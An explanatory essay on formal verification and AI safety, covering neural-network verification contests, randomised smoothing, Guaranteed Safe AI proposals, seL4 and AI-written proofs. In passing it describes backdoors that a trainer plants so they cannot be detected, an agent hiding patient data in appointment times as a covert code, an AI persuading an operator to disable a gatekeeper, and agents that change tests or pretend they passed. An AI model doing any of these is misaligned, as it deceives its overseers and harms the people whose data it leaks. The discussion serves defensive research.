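| Network | Parameters | Specification | Time limit per problem | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys rules about the aircraft's positions and motion | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | Same verdict throughout a region around a sentence | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
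| Photo classifier, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Pixel changes of up to 1/255 leave the label unchanged | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Large photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them leave the label unchanged | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

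Verification has improved a lot on the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first posed them, some took days to check and the checks on others never finished. Three verifiers have now settled all 186 within the time limit.

The entrants vote on which problems go into the main track, so the overall figure of 94 per cent is not a success rate for neural networks in general. The winner settled 38 of a set of 60 problems that the organisers included for their difficulty. These problems came from networks whose developers had trained them to be easy to prove robust, which lowers accuracy. One network labelled 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct label under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

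Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from one entrant, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. This result is hard to check because the people who designed the set had removed most of the cases with counterexamples. There is also reason for doubt, since ACT gave ten faulty answers elsewhere. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. The proof about absolute values made a similar assumption, that integers were unlimited. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

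### How far this is from a language model

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. Size is only part of the difficulty. VGG-16 is itself slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, using two graphics processors, but it had only one hidden layer. The vision transformers in the competition had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the winner failed on more than a third of the problems involving them.

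Proofs about language models have so far covered only small parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on the attention in GPT-2's early layers. For changes of size 0.001, its method certified 48 per cent of the cases tested in the second layer, compared with 0.2 per cent for CROWN.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify properties of single layers when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. They estimate each layer's inputs from examples, without proving what the earlier layers can produce, because, they write, verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The proofs about single layers therefore do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

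They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. But if the specification says that the prediction must stay the same, these cases are counterexamples, and no verifier can prove the specification, however fast it runs.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more optimistic prediction, that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. That seems possible, given the progress on collision avoidance. Researchers would still have to decide which properties are worth proving.

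### Certificates with a stated confidence

Randomised smoothing avoids the computation needed to analyse a network by treating it as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and replaces the network's original answer with the most common label.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how stable this vote is. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p greater than one half. The vote then has the same winner for every image within a distance σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p) of the original, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

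Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, testers can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.46σ. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius grows only to about 3.20σ. If p is at least as high as estimated, the guarantee covers every image within the radius, including any an attacker might choose. The chance that an unlucky sample of noise produces a false certificate is at most 1 in 1,000.

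The amount of computation depends on how many times the testers run the network, so the method works on networks far too large for the verifiers in VNN-COMP. But the certificate applies only to the vote, so the developer has to deploy the vote instead of the original network. Adding more noise extends the radius but makes the vote less accurate. Text has no direct equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, so versions for language models delete or replace words at random.

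Other methods make different probabilistic claims. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks rigorous bounds on how often a language model produces a rare unsafe output. Such a bound applies to the failure rate and doesn't prove that the model is safe on every input.

### Why robustness is not safety

Suppose the hospital could prove that its agent refuses one particular request for a patient record, even if the sender replaces any of its words with synonyms. This would be an impressive result for a large language model, but an attacker could write a different request. Proving the same for a million requests would cover only those requests and their synonym variants.

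Robustness also means only that small changes to an input don't change the answer, which may be wrong. If the agent wrongly agrees to send a record, a robustness proof can show that it will still agree when the request changes slightly. An agent may also help cause harm in ways that don't depend on a small change to an input, such as taking a series of steps that are each harmless or giving an ordinary answer to someone who misuses it.

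The sentence filter in VNN-COMP comes closest to the hospital's problem, and one of its two versions deals with medical questions to chatbots. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence with the same meaning, then used a language model to turn the original and each rewording into a point with 30 coordinates. The specification requires a small network to give the same verdict for every point in the smallest box that contains them. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

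These verdicts are weaker evidence about sentences than they seem. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A rewording that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also covers only the filter, not the language model that computes the 30 numbers.

Specifications can be more meaningful when the inputs are physical quantities. In the collision-avoidance networks, a range of inputs corresponds to a range of flight situations, and engineers can say what advice would be wrong in each. No comparable set of numbers describes all the requests whose answers would help someone do harm.

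Researchers can instead look inside the model for signs of a harmful topic, using a second network that picks out "features", patterns of activity that they can label with terms such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff found that rewording a sentence can change which features are strongest. In their example, rewording a sentence about culturing a pathogen made its features suggest workplace culture, so someone who relied on them would have let the request through. Even after they retrained the second network to track GPT-2 more closely, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to survive the changes they considered.

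### Faults that nobody can find efficiently

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a fault in a model that no efficient method can detect. The trainer can then change the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The most general version of the result applies when investigators can only run the model. For some kinds of network, the fault stays hidden even if they can read every weight.

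This also limits what a verifier can do for honest developers. Suppose no efficient method can distinguish a clean network from a tampered one, and the specification forbids the planted fault. A sound verifier must reject the tampered network. If the verifier is also efficient, it must nearly always reject the clean network too, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them.

The result does not show that ordinary training creates such faults. It matters most when a hospital gets a model from a supplier it does not trust, because no efficient inspection can reliably show that the finished model has no planted fault. The hospital would need evidence about how the supplier trained the model, or protections that work whatever the model does. Randomised smoothing is a limited example. Its certificate for the vote holds even if the underlying network has a planted fault.

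Großmann cites a related result by Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like the planted faults, these models were built deliberately.

### The "Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) builds a much broader argument on hardness results. Yao argues that society will demand ever lower failure rates as AI systems become more capable and so can do more damage, but that verifying that a highly capable system meets such a demand is intractable. Yao also draws on geometry, statistics, information theory and the dynamics of training, and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

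Yao's central theorem is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. This corresponds to the result for ReLU networks, where deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so establishing that there is none is coNP-complete. The theorem is plausible for the flexible systems Yao considers, and it has the same limits as other worst-case results.

Yao then extends the theorem to systems that may sometimes fail, but only for tolerances below the smallest failure rate that an imperfect system could have. For an agent that reads 4,000-bit messages, all equally likely, that rate is one message in 2<sup>4000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−1204</sup>. A tolerance of 10<sup>−9</sup> is far above this, and longer messages widen the gap, so the theorem does not cover it, although Yao places it "squarely within this intractable region". A few billion randomly chosen messages tested without a failure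 could support a claim that the failure rate is below 10<sup>−9</sup>, whatever the length of the messages, which is a lot of testing but not intractable in the theorem's sense.

The geometric argument is weaker. Yao claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would almost never be safe. A counterexample is a network that outputs w × relu(x) for x between −1 and 1, with the rule that the output must not exceed 1. Every weight w up to 1 is safe, which is three quarters of the range from −2 to 2. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) fell below the chosen hazard threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but it shows only that such policies were rare in that sample. Another calculation makes safe systems scarce by assuming that exactly one behaviour is safe, but a hospital agent could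 obey the rule about records in many ways.

Yao argues that worst-case results matter even for typical systems, because a capable AI searches for edge cases and so makes every deployment a worst case. This confuses the worst input with the worst network. An attacker or a misaligned agent may well find the input on which a given network does the most harm, which is a good reason to want proofs that cover every input. But the hardness theorems are about networks that are difficult to verify, and developers can decline to deploy a network that their verifier can't handle. Yao's argument would be stronger for a network that an AI had designed to defeat the verifier.

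The theorems do support the narrower conclusion that developers should not expect an efficient verifier for whatever network their training produces. Yao suggests limiting capability so that verification stays feasible, accepting statistical evidence, or finding ways to build systems that are safe by construction. These suggestions fit the narrower conclusion better than the claim of impossibility does.

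Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a complex task, and that safety depends on rules they can't write down either. A faster verifier would not solve this problem, because it would still need a specification to check the network against.

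## Can safety in the real world be specified and proved?

Proofs that an AI system won't cause real-world harm look achievable where scientists can model its surroundings well and engineers can specify which outcomes to avoid, as with an electricity grid, but they look out of reach for an agent that can write anything to anyone. A robustness specification only relates a network's outputs to its inputs. Harm happens after the output, so a proof that rules out harm must also describe the world the output affects.

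### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, or sets a limit on their probability. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

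David Dalrymple, the lead author, also set up a research programme on the idea at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme's founding document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI act only within limits that a verifier has approved. For an electricity grid, one of the suggested uses, the process could go like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a world model of the grid, which covers how demand varies, what each power station can supply and how hot the lines get. Human experts audit it.
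2. They write a specification, such as that the probability of any line overheating in the next hour must be at most one in a million.
3. An AI system proposes a schedule for the power stations and searches for a proof that the schedule meets the specification.
4. A small, separate program checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper passes the schedule to the grid. If not, a backup controller takes over, which is less efficient but has stronger guarantees.

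This version requires no proof about the weights of the AI that makes the proposals. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software on random inputs, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small language model is far too large to verify. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), but replies that the guarantees do not depend on verifying large AI models.

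The guarantee is usually a bound on a probability. For every starting condition c that the world model allows, it states that

P(violation | c) ≤ p.

An ordinary evaluation estimates how often the AI fails on the cases that testers chose. A proved bound has to hold from every starting condition, including those nobody tested. The world model may also give a probability distribution for tomorrow's demand but none for a saboteur's choice of target, so the proof has to cover every target.

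Small risks add up over time. If the probability of a violation in each period is at most ε, regardless of what happened before, the probability of no violation in n periods is at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. A limit of one in a million per hour therefore allows a risk of up to about 0.9 per cent per year.

A specification of harm also needs a point of comparison, because people get hurt in power cuts that no AI caused. Dalrymple's example is a limit on the probability that the AI's actions injure someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To verify that limit, the world model has to predict what would have happened without the AI's actions.

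Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world and so needs no model. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in any context, though a guarantee for one application needs much less.

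The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. At level 6, the verifier produces an estimate that would approach the right probability given enough computing time. Level 7 adds a search for the worst values of the quantities the model leaves open. Level 8 also limits how far off the estimate can be after a finite amount of computation. At level 9, the verifier proves an upper bound on the probability, and this bound is certain to be correct if the world model is correct. ARIA's programme aimed for levels 2 to 4 for world models and 7 to 9 for verifiers. At verifier level 7, the estimate may still be too optimistic when the computation stops, because the search may have missed a way for things to go wrong.

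### Is proof the only path to controllable AI?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect eventually to surpass the best humans. In their plan, powerful computers would run only software that came with a proof that it met agreed safety rules. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesisers would also require proofs before they acted. An AI could write both the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be very small; one that can check proofs from across mathematics has only 300 lines.

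They expect the deployed software to be ordinary code, which is easier to verify than neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful methods by learning, and AI tools would then translate these methods into code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only path to safe AI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that if a statement can't be proved from a set of axioms, it is false in some situation that fits the axioms. (Gödel's incompleteness theorem is a different result.) They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful and malicious AI may find.

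But a situation that fits the axioms may be impossible in the real world. Suppose the axioms for a power grid omit the fact that a certain switch is welded shut. Then there may be no proof that the switch stays closed, even though no AI can open it by sending a command. The argument works better for a finite computer with a complete description, because checking every possible state would amount to a proof. But that proof may be too long to find, so the lack of a known proof does not show that a system has a flaw.

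Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that people can fully trust only proofs, since an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. But a proof about the physical world depends on a world model, and people trust the model because of measurements and expert judgement, which an adversary could also manipulate. The proof therefore only reduces the number of things that people need evidence about.

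Their prediction that AI would make proofs much easier to find has held up better. AI systems have improved greatly at finding proofs since 2023. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) already expected AI to help with proofs, but argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people write the model and the specification.

### Can the world model be good enough?

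Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

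Omohundro replies that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has models and design rules that make its problems manageable. This is a good answer for computer chips, whose makers follow such rules. It is less convincing for a human body, because knowing the laws that govern its particles does not let us calculate what the body will do.

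Ammann has a better reply, which is that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the real temperature always stays below 50, a proof that relies on this limit is valid, even though the model can't predict the temperature on any given day. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't.

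The limits are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, the real world will sometimes fall outside them and the proof will not apply. If they are too wide, the verifier will reject nearly everything the AI proposes. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that it had no certified limit on its error. A monitor could switch to a backup controller when measurements depart from the model, provided that it detects the departure in time.

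Dickson also objects that a model needs data about the world's starting state. Scientists at Google needed several years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the result took 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain in the same detail would take 1.4 million petabytes. Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data, and that a proof can cover a range of starting conditions.

How well this works depends on how quickly small differences grow. If the uncertainty about a quantity doubled every hour, it would be almost 17 million times as large after a day, and the range would soon be too wide to be useful. One remedy is to verify the system only for a short period, after which it must be verified again or shut down.

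A valid proof may also not describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the proof and contain no defects or hidden back doors. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can check even less. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods to show that a proof belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it since, but she accepts that the hardware must be trustworthy too. Tegmark and Omohundro list proving that a device will detect tampering as an unsolved problem. Dickson expects any such guarantee to require continuous physical inspection, which would be expensive but perhaps acceptable for a small number of dangerous machines.

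Hatfield-Dodds complains more generally that the proposal has "just moved" the problem into the world model. He would prefer researchers to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann points out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can examine them. Both points seem right to me as far as they go. A written assumption is easier to criticise, but it still needs evidence.

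### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

Much of the argument concerns machines that make DNA to order, which could help someone build a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesise substances "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

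Omohundro has since said that he and Tegmark meant a machine proved to make only sequences on a biosafety board's permitted list, not one that works out which sequences are safe. Ammann suggests a specification between these two. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She grants that the full scheme is too hard for current methods.

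| What the proof would show | What people have to model or trust | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is harmless to people | Its effects on the whole body | Nobody can yet write the model |
| No protein in the virus can get it into a human cell | How pairs of proteins interact | Misses genes for toxins; blocks some useful gene therapies |
| The sequence is on the approved list | The board's judgement and the machine's hardware | Misses mistakes in the list; blocks new sequences until the board approves them |

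The approved list is the most practical of these because it leaves the biological questions to the board. The proof then shows only that a machine follows the list, not that the listed sequences are safe.

### Specifications that do not exist

Even a perfect world model would not help if nobody could say what the AI must avoid. Mike Dodds of Galois, a formal methods company, argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that software engineers normally face this problem. He thinks that with enough money, engineers could verify GCC, a large and widely used compiler, because they know what a compiler should do and have already verified a smaller one. They could not verify a web browser, because there is no precise statement of what a browser is, and he doubts that anyone can write a coherent one.

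In Dodds's experience, the most useful specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic software and the small cores of some operating systems have specifications like this, and formal verification has succeeded on them. Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative part of software.

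Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further and argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits. The paper supports this partly by proving that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. Like the similar result for ReLU networks, this concerns the worst case, so some specifications may still be easy to check.

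Ammann replies that a safety specification only has to rule out certain states of the world, not capture everything people want, and that it can rule out more than necessary to be safe. AI tools could look for gaps by generating cases that satisfy the specification but that people would object to. She adds that other ways of making AI safe also have to turn human intentions into something a machine can follow, often less openly. These replies are reasonable for physical limits, such as keeping a power line from overheating, but they work less well when the unacceptable outcome is a person gaining certain knowledge.

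### "Never reveal a patient's condition"

Suppose the hospital wants its agent never to reveal a patient's condition to anyone who is not entitled to know it. A simple specification would be:

```
for every message to an address outside the hospital:
the text does not contain both a patient's name
and a word from the list of illnesses
```

A program can easily check this rule, and it would stop "Anna Lind has diabetes". It would not stop "Anna Lind's chemotherapy starts on Monday", which names no illness but strongly implies that she has cancer. The hospital could add treatments to the list, but the agent could still write "the teacher in bed 12 has diabetes" or misspell the illness. The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as an email to a patient called Mr Parkinson that begins "Mr Parkinson's appointment is at ten".

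A better specification would refer to what the recipient learns. It might require that, for every patient and every illness, the recipient should consider the illness no more likely after reading the message than before. This covers hints as well as names. Suppose the agent tells Anna Lind's employer that she will be at the hospital every Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning. If 1 per cent of patients have kidney failure, and 90 per cent of those but only 0.5 per cent of the others come at these times, the probability that she has kidney failure is now

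(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 65 per cent.

To apply this specification, the verifier needs a model of what each recipient already knows. Someone who doesn't know the hospital learns little from "Your brother is on ward 7", but a former nurse who knows that ward 7 treats psychiatric patients learns a great deal. If the model leaves out the nurse's knowledge, the verifier will approve the message. The specification also blocks almost every useful message. Even a request for a taxi to collect Anna Lind from the hospital slightly raises the probability that she has each of a hundred illnesses. The hospital could allow each message to raise a probability by up to five percentage points, but ten such messages could then raise it from 1 per cent to 51.

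The hospital could instead copy Omohundro's approved list and let the agent send only fixed sentences, such as "Your appointment is on [date] at [time]", and only to the address in the patient's file. Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule. But the agent could no longer answer a question about parking, and the hospital would lose much of its reason for using a language model. Some leaks would remain, since a relative who reads the patient's email might work out what three appointments a week mean.

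A dishonest agent could even use appointment times as a code. With 32 free slots to choose from, it could tell an accomplice which of 32 illnesses a patient has. To counter such hidden messages, Ammann would require a proof that the output is the only correct one. If the agent must always offer the earliest free slot, it can only offer that slot or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

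### Where the proposal works

Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude most of these difficulties. Scientists should broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it, and small differences in its starting state should not make predictions unreliable. Ideally, the problem is hard only because the system has many parts. Candidates include electricity grids, supply chains and mobile phone networks. Ammann also recommends the approach for grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

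Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that the approach is important. The criticism applies most strongly to Tegmark and Omohundro, whose conclusion requires proofs wherever a powerful AI could do serious damage. A guarantee for the grid, for example, does not protect against an AI that persuades an official to release a virus. ARIA has since revised its programme, as its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* explains.

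Supporters can answer that many narrow guarantees would still make society harder to attack. Omohundro describes his aim as protecting infrastructure from AI, which is easier to specify than preventing an AI from harming anything anywhere. Engineers can protect a computer by describing that computer and the ways into it, but to prove that a program will never damage other people's systems, they would need to describe all of those systems, including faults nobody has found. Omohundro accepts that an AI that hid and gathered resources outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

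Even on the grid, some assumptions have no proof. Engineers can measure how hot the lines get, but they cannot prove that next summer will stay within the model's range. They also have to trust that the installed gatekeeper is the one in the proof, and that the AI has no other way to affect the grid, such as persuading an operator to switch off the gatekeeper.

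## What does a proof about the software around a model establish?

A proof about the software around a model can guarantee that the software enforces an exact rule, such as which files an agent may open, whatever the model does. In 2026, AI systems took weeks to write such proofs for software that experts would once have needed years to verify. But the guarantee covers only the rule as written, and the hospital's rule about patient records is hard to write in a form that a program can check.

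### Why ordinary code is easier to specify

A proof about an electricity grid needs a model of how demand varies and how hot the lines get. A proof about a mail gateway needs to model much less, because the gateway's specification can refer only to addresses and characters, which the gateway reads directly. Programmers also wrote the gateway's instructions one by one, and each instruction has a defined effect.

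Suppose every record number in the hospital is "HR" followed by eight digits. In plain words, the gateway could work like this:

```
input: an address and a text
promise: no text with a record number goes to an outside address
if the address is inside the hospital, forward the message and stop
otherwise, go through the text from the first character to the last
    if a record number starts at this character, block the message and stop
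forward the message
```

Messages to inside addresses cannot break the promise. For messages to outside addresses, the proof shows that if the gateway has checked k characters without blocking the message, no record number starts at any of them. This is true when k is 0. If a record number starts at the next character, the gateway blocks the message. If not, the statement is also true for k + 1. The gateway forwards a message only after checking its last character, so the text of a forwarded message contains no record number. This holds for texts of any length, whoever or whatever wrote them.

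Other software around an agent, such as a sandbox, has similar specifications. A sandbox limits which files and network connections a program can use.

| Software | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Core of an operating system | A program can use only the memory and connections it has permission to use | Misuse of those permissions |
| Sandbox | The agent can open only the listed files and can reach only the gateway | What the agent does with those files |
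| Mail gateway | No record number goes to an outside address | Disclosures without a record number |
| Encryption | Only the holder of a key can read a message, if certain mathematical problems are hard | Whether the right person holds the key |

None of these specifications depends on what a message means. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Alperen Keles (2026) observes that clean specifications are harder to find in the parts of software closest to the user. Engineers can describe a database's simple interface mathematically, but no formula describes a good screen layout. An agent that writes to patients works very close to the user, so a clean specification for its messages is likely to be hard to find.

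### seL4 and an unmanned helicopter

The best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is a small core that controls which memory each program can use and which other programs it can contact. In 2009, a research team in Australia proved that seL4's C code always behaves as its specification requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, which is fewer than two lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel, which had about 40 million lines in 2025, would take about 92,000 person-years.

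seL4's original proof assumed that the compiler correctly translated C into machine instructions and that the processor worked as modelled. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The assumption about the processor mattered in 2018, when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that let one program infer another's secrets from how long certain operations take. seL4's proofs did not cover such leaks because the model left out timing.

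DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The test vehicles included Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. When the programme started, a red team (hackers who attack a system to test it) could take over such vehicles fairly easily. Engineers then rebuilt the most important software and divided the helicopter's computer into compartments, using seL4 to keep them apart. They left some ordinary, unverified software in its own compartment. In 2015 the red team was given access to one compartment and six weeks to reach the flight controls, but it could not reach them.

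Six weeks without a break-in is a finite test, and is not strong evidence that an attacker with a year would fail. The proof, if its assumptions hold, also rules out any program escaping its compartment through a mistake in the verified part of the kernel, but nobody proved that the whole helicopter was safe.

The experiment is encouraging for AI because the red team started from inside the system, as a misbehaving model would. But the helicopter's camera, for instance, never needs to control the rotors, so engineers can cut the connection between them. They can't cut off the hospital agent's email in the same way, because the agent has to send email to do its job.

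### No crash on any input

Much of the software around an agent is third-party code, such as a library for unpacking attachments. If that code mishandles memory, a carefully designed attachment may take over the program that opens it. The hospital's agent writes the messages that the gateway reads, so a fault like this could let the agent switch off the gateway's check.

Developers usually look for such faults by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but it can run a faulty line many times without using the values that cause the fault. In 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. According to Anthropic, which developed the model, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

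Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned fuzz tests into proofs. The study, which Anthropic published in October 2026 with the formal methods company Theorem, covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes inputs to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property that Claude proved for each of the 239 entry points. In plain words, it is:

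```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
the compiled program exits normally,
with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. An assertion is a check a programmer writes into the code, so the strength of the theorem depends on which assertions the fuzz test contains. If a test for a compression library asserts that unpacking a packed file gives back the original, the proof covers that too. If the test has no assertions, a library that returned an empty file every time could still satisfy the theorem.

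Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they are 900 times as long as the seL4 proof, and Keles puts their length at a billion lines. But the seL4 team proved that a kernel does what it should, while most of Claude's proofs show that programs do not fail in certain ways.

Anthropic reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years, and Claude patched bugs it found. Claude did not find a proof for some entry points, so the figure of 239 is not a success rate.

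The theorem applies to a simplified computer. Each program has a fixed amount of memory and a single thread, so it does one thing at a time. It runs under a mathematical description of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a design with relatively simple instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the study's caveat that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the designs in most personal computers and phones.

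The same source code compiles to a different program on another processor. The routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions in the small C standard library that the RISC-V programs use, and 316 in the version that ran on Leip's x86 machine. Leip and colleagues nevertheless proved a security property of a complete x86 program, from launch to exit, about six weeks after their project began. Their theorem allows the program to crash during startup. It also assumes a particular processor, a Linux kernel on which certain memory requests never fail, and no outside interference.

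A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a gateway might treat every address that contains the hospital's name as internal. It would then forward records to anyone who registered a website with that name in its address, and the no-crash theorem could still be true.

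### Proofs about encryption in Signal

Google DeepMind attempted a richer specification in November 2026. Its system AlphaProof Code, a group of AI agents based on the company's Gemini models, proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that the proof covers Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. They report that the proof is over three million lines long, while press reports say six million or more.

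The technology writer Jörg Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove and the agents found the proofs, which took four weeks. People had to review only about 1 per cent of the code. As a test, DeepMind put two long-fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the software, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. This is a useful check on the specification, because one that was too weak would have let the bugs through. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the specification may still miss others.

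EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole software library. Encryption also protects a message only in transit and cannot determine who ought to receive it, so the hospital's agent could still send a record to the wrong person over Signal.

### Why people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust

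Nobody has to trust Claude or Gemini to accept these proofs. Claude wrote its proofs about the libraries in Rocq, and AlphaProof Code used Lean. Rocq and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check proofs written by people or AI systems. Each step in a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. For example, one rule allows the step "B" after the steps "A" and "if A, then B". To check this, the computer only has to compare symbols.

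Leo Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), explains that each proof assistant relies on a small core that checks every step. (This is not the Yao who wrote *The Alignment Trap*.) The core rejects an invalid step whether it results from carelessness or deception. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and makes it try again. Tests give less protection against a dishonest programmer. Yao notes that AI agents sometimes change the tests, write code that handles only the tested cases, or pretend that the tests have passed.

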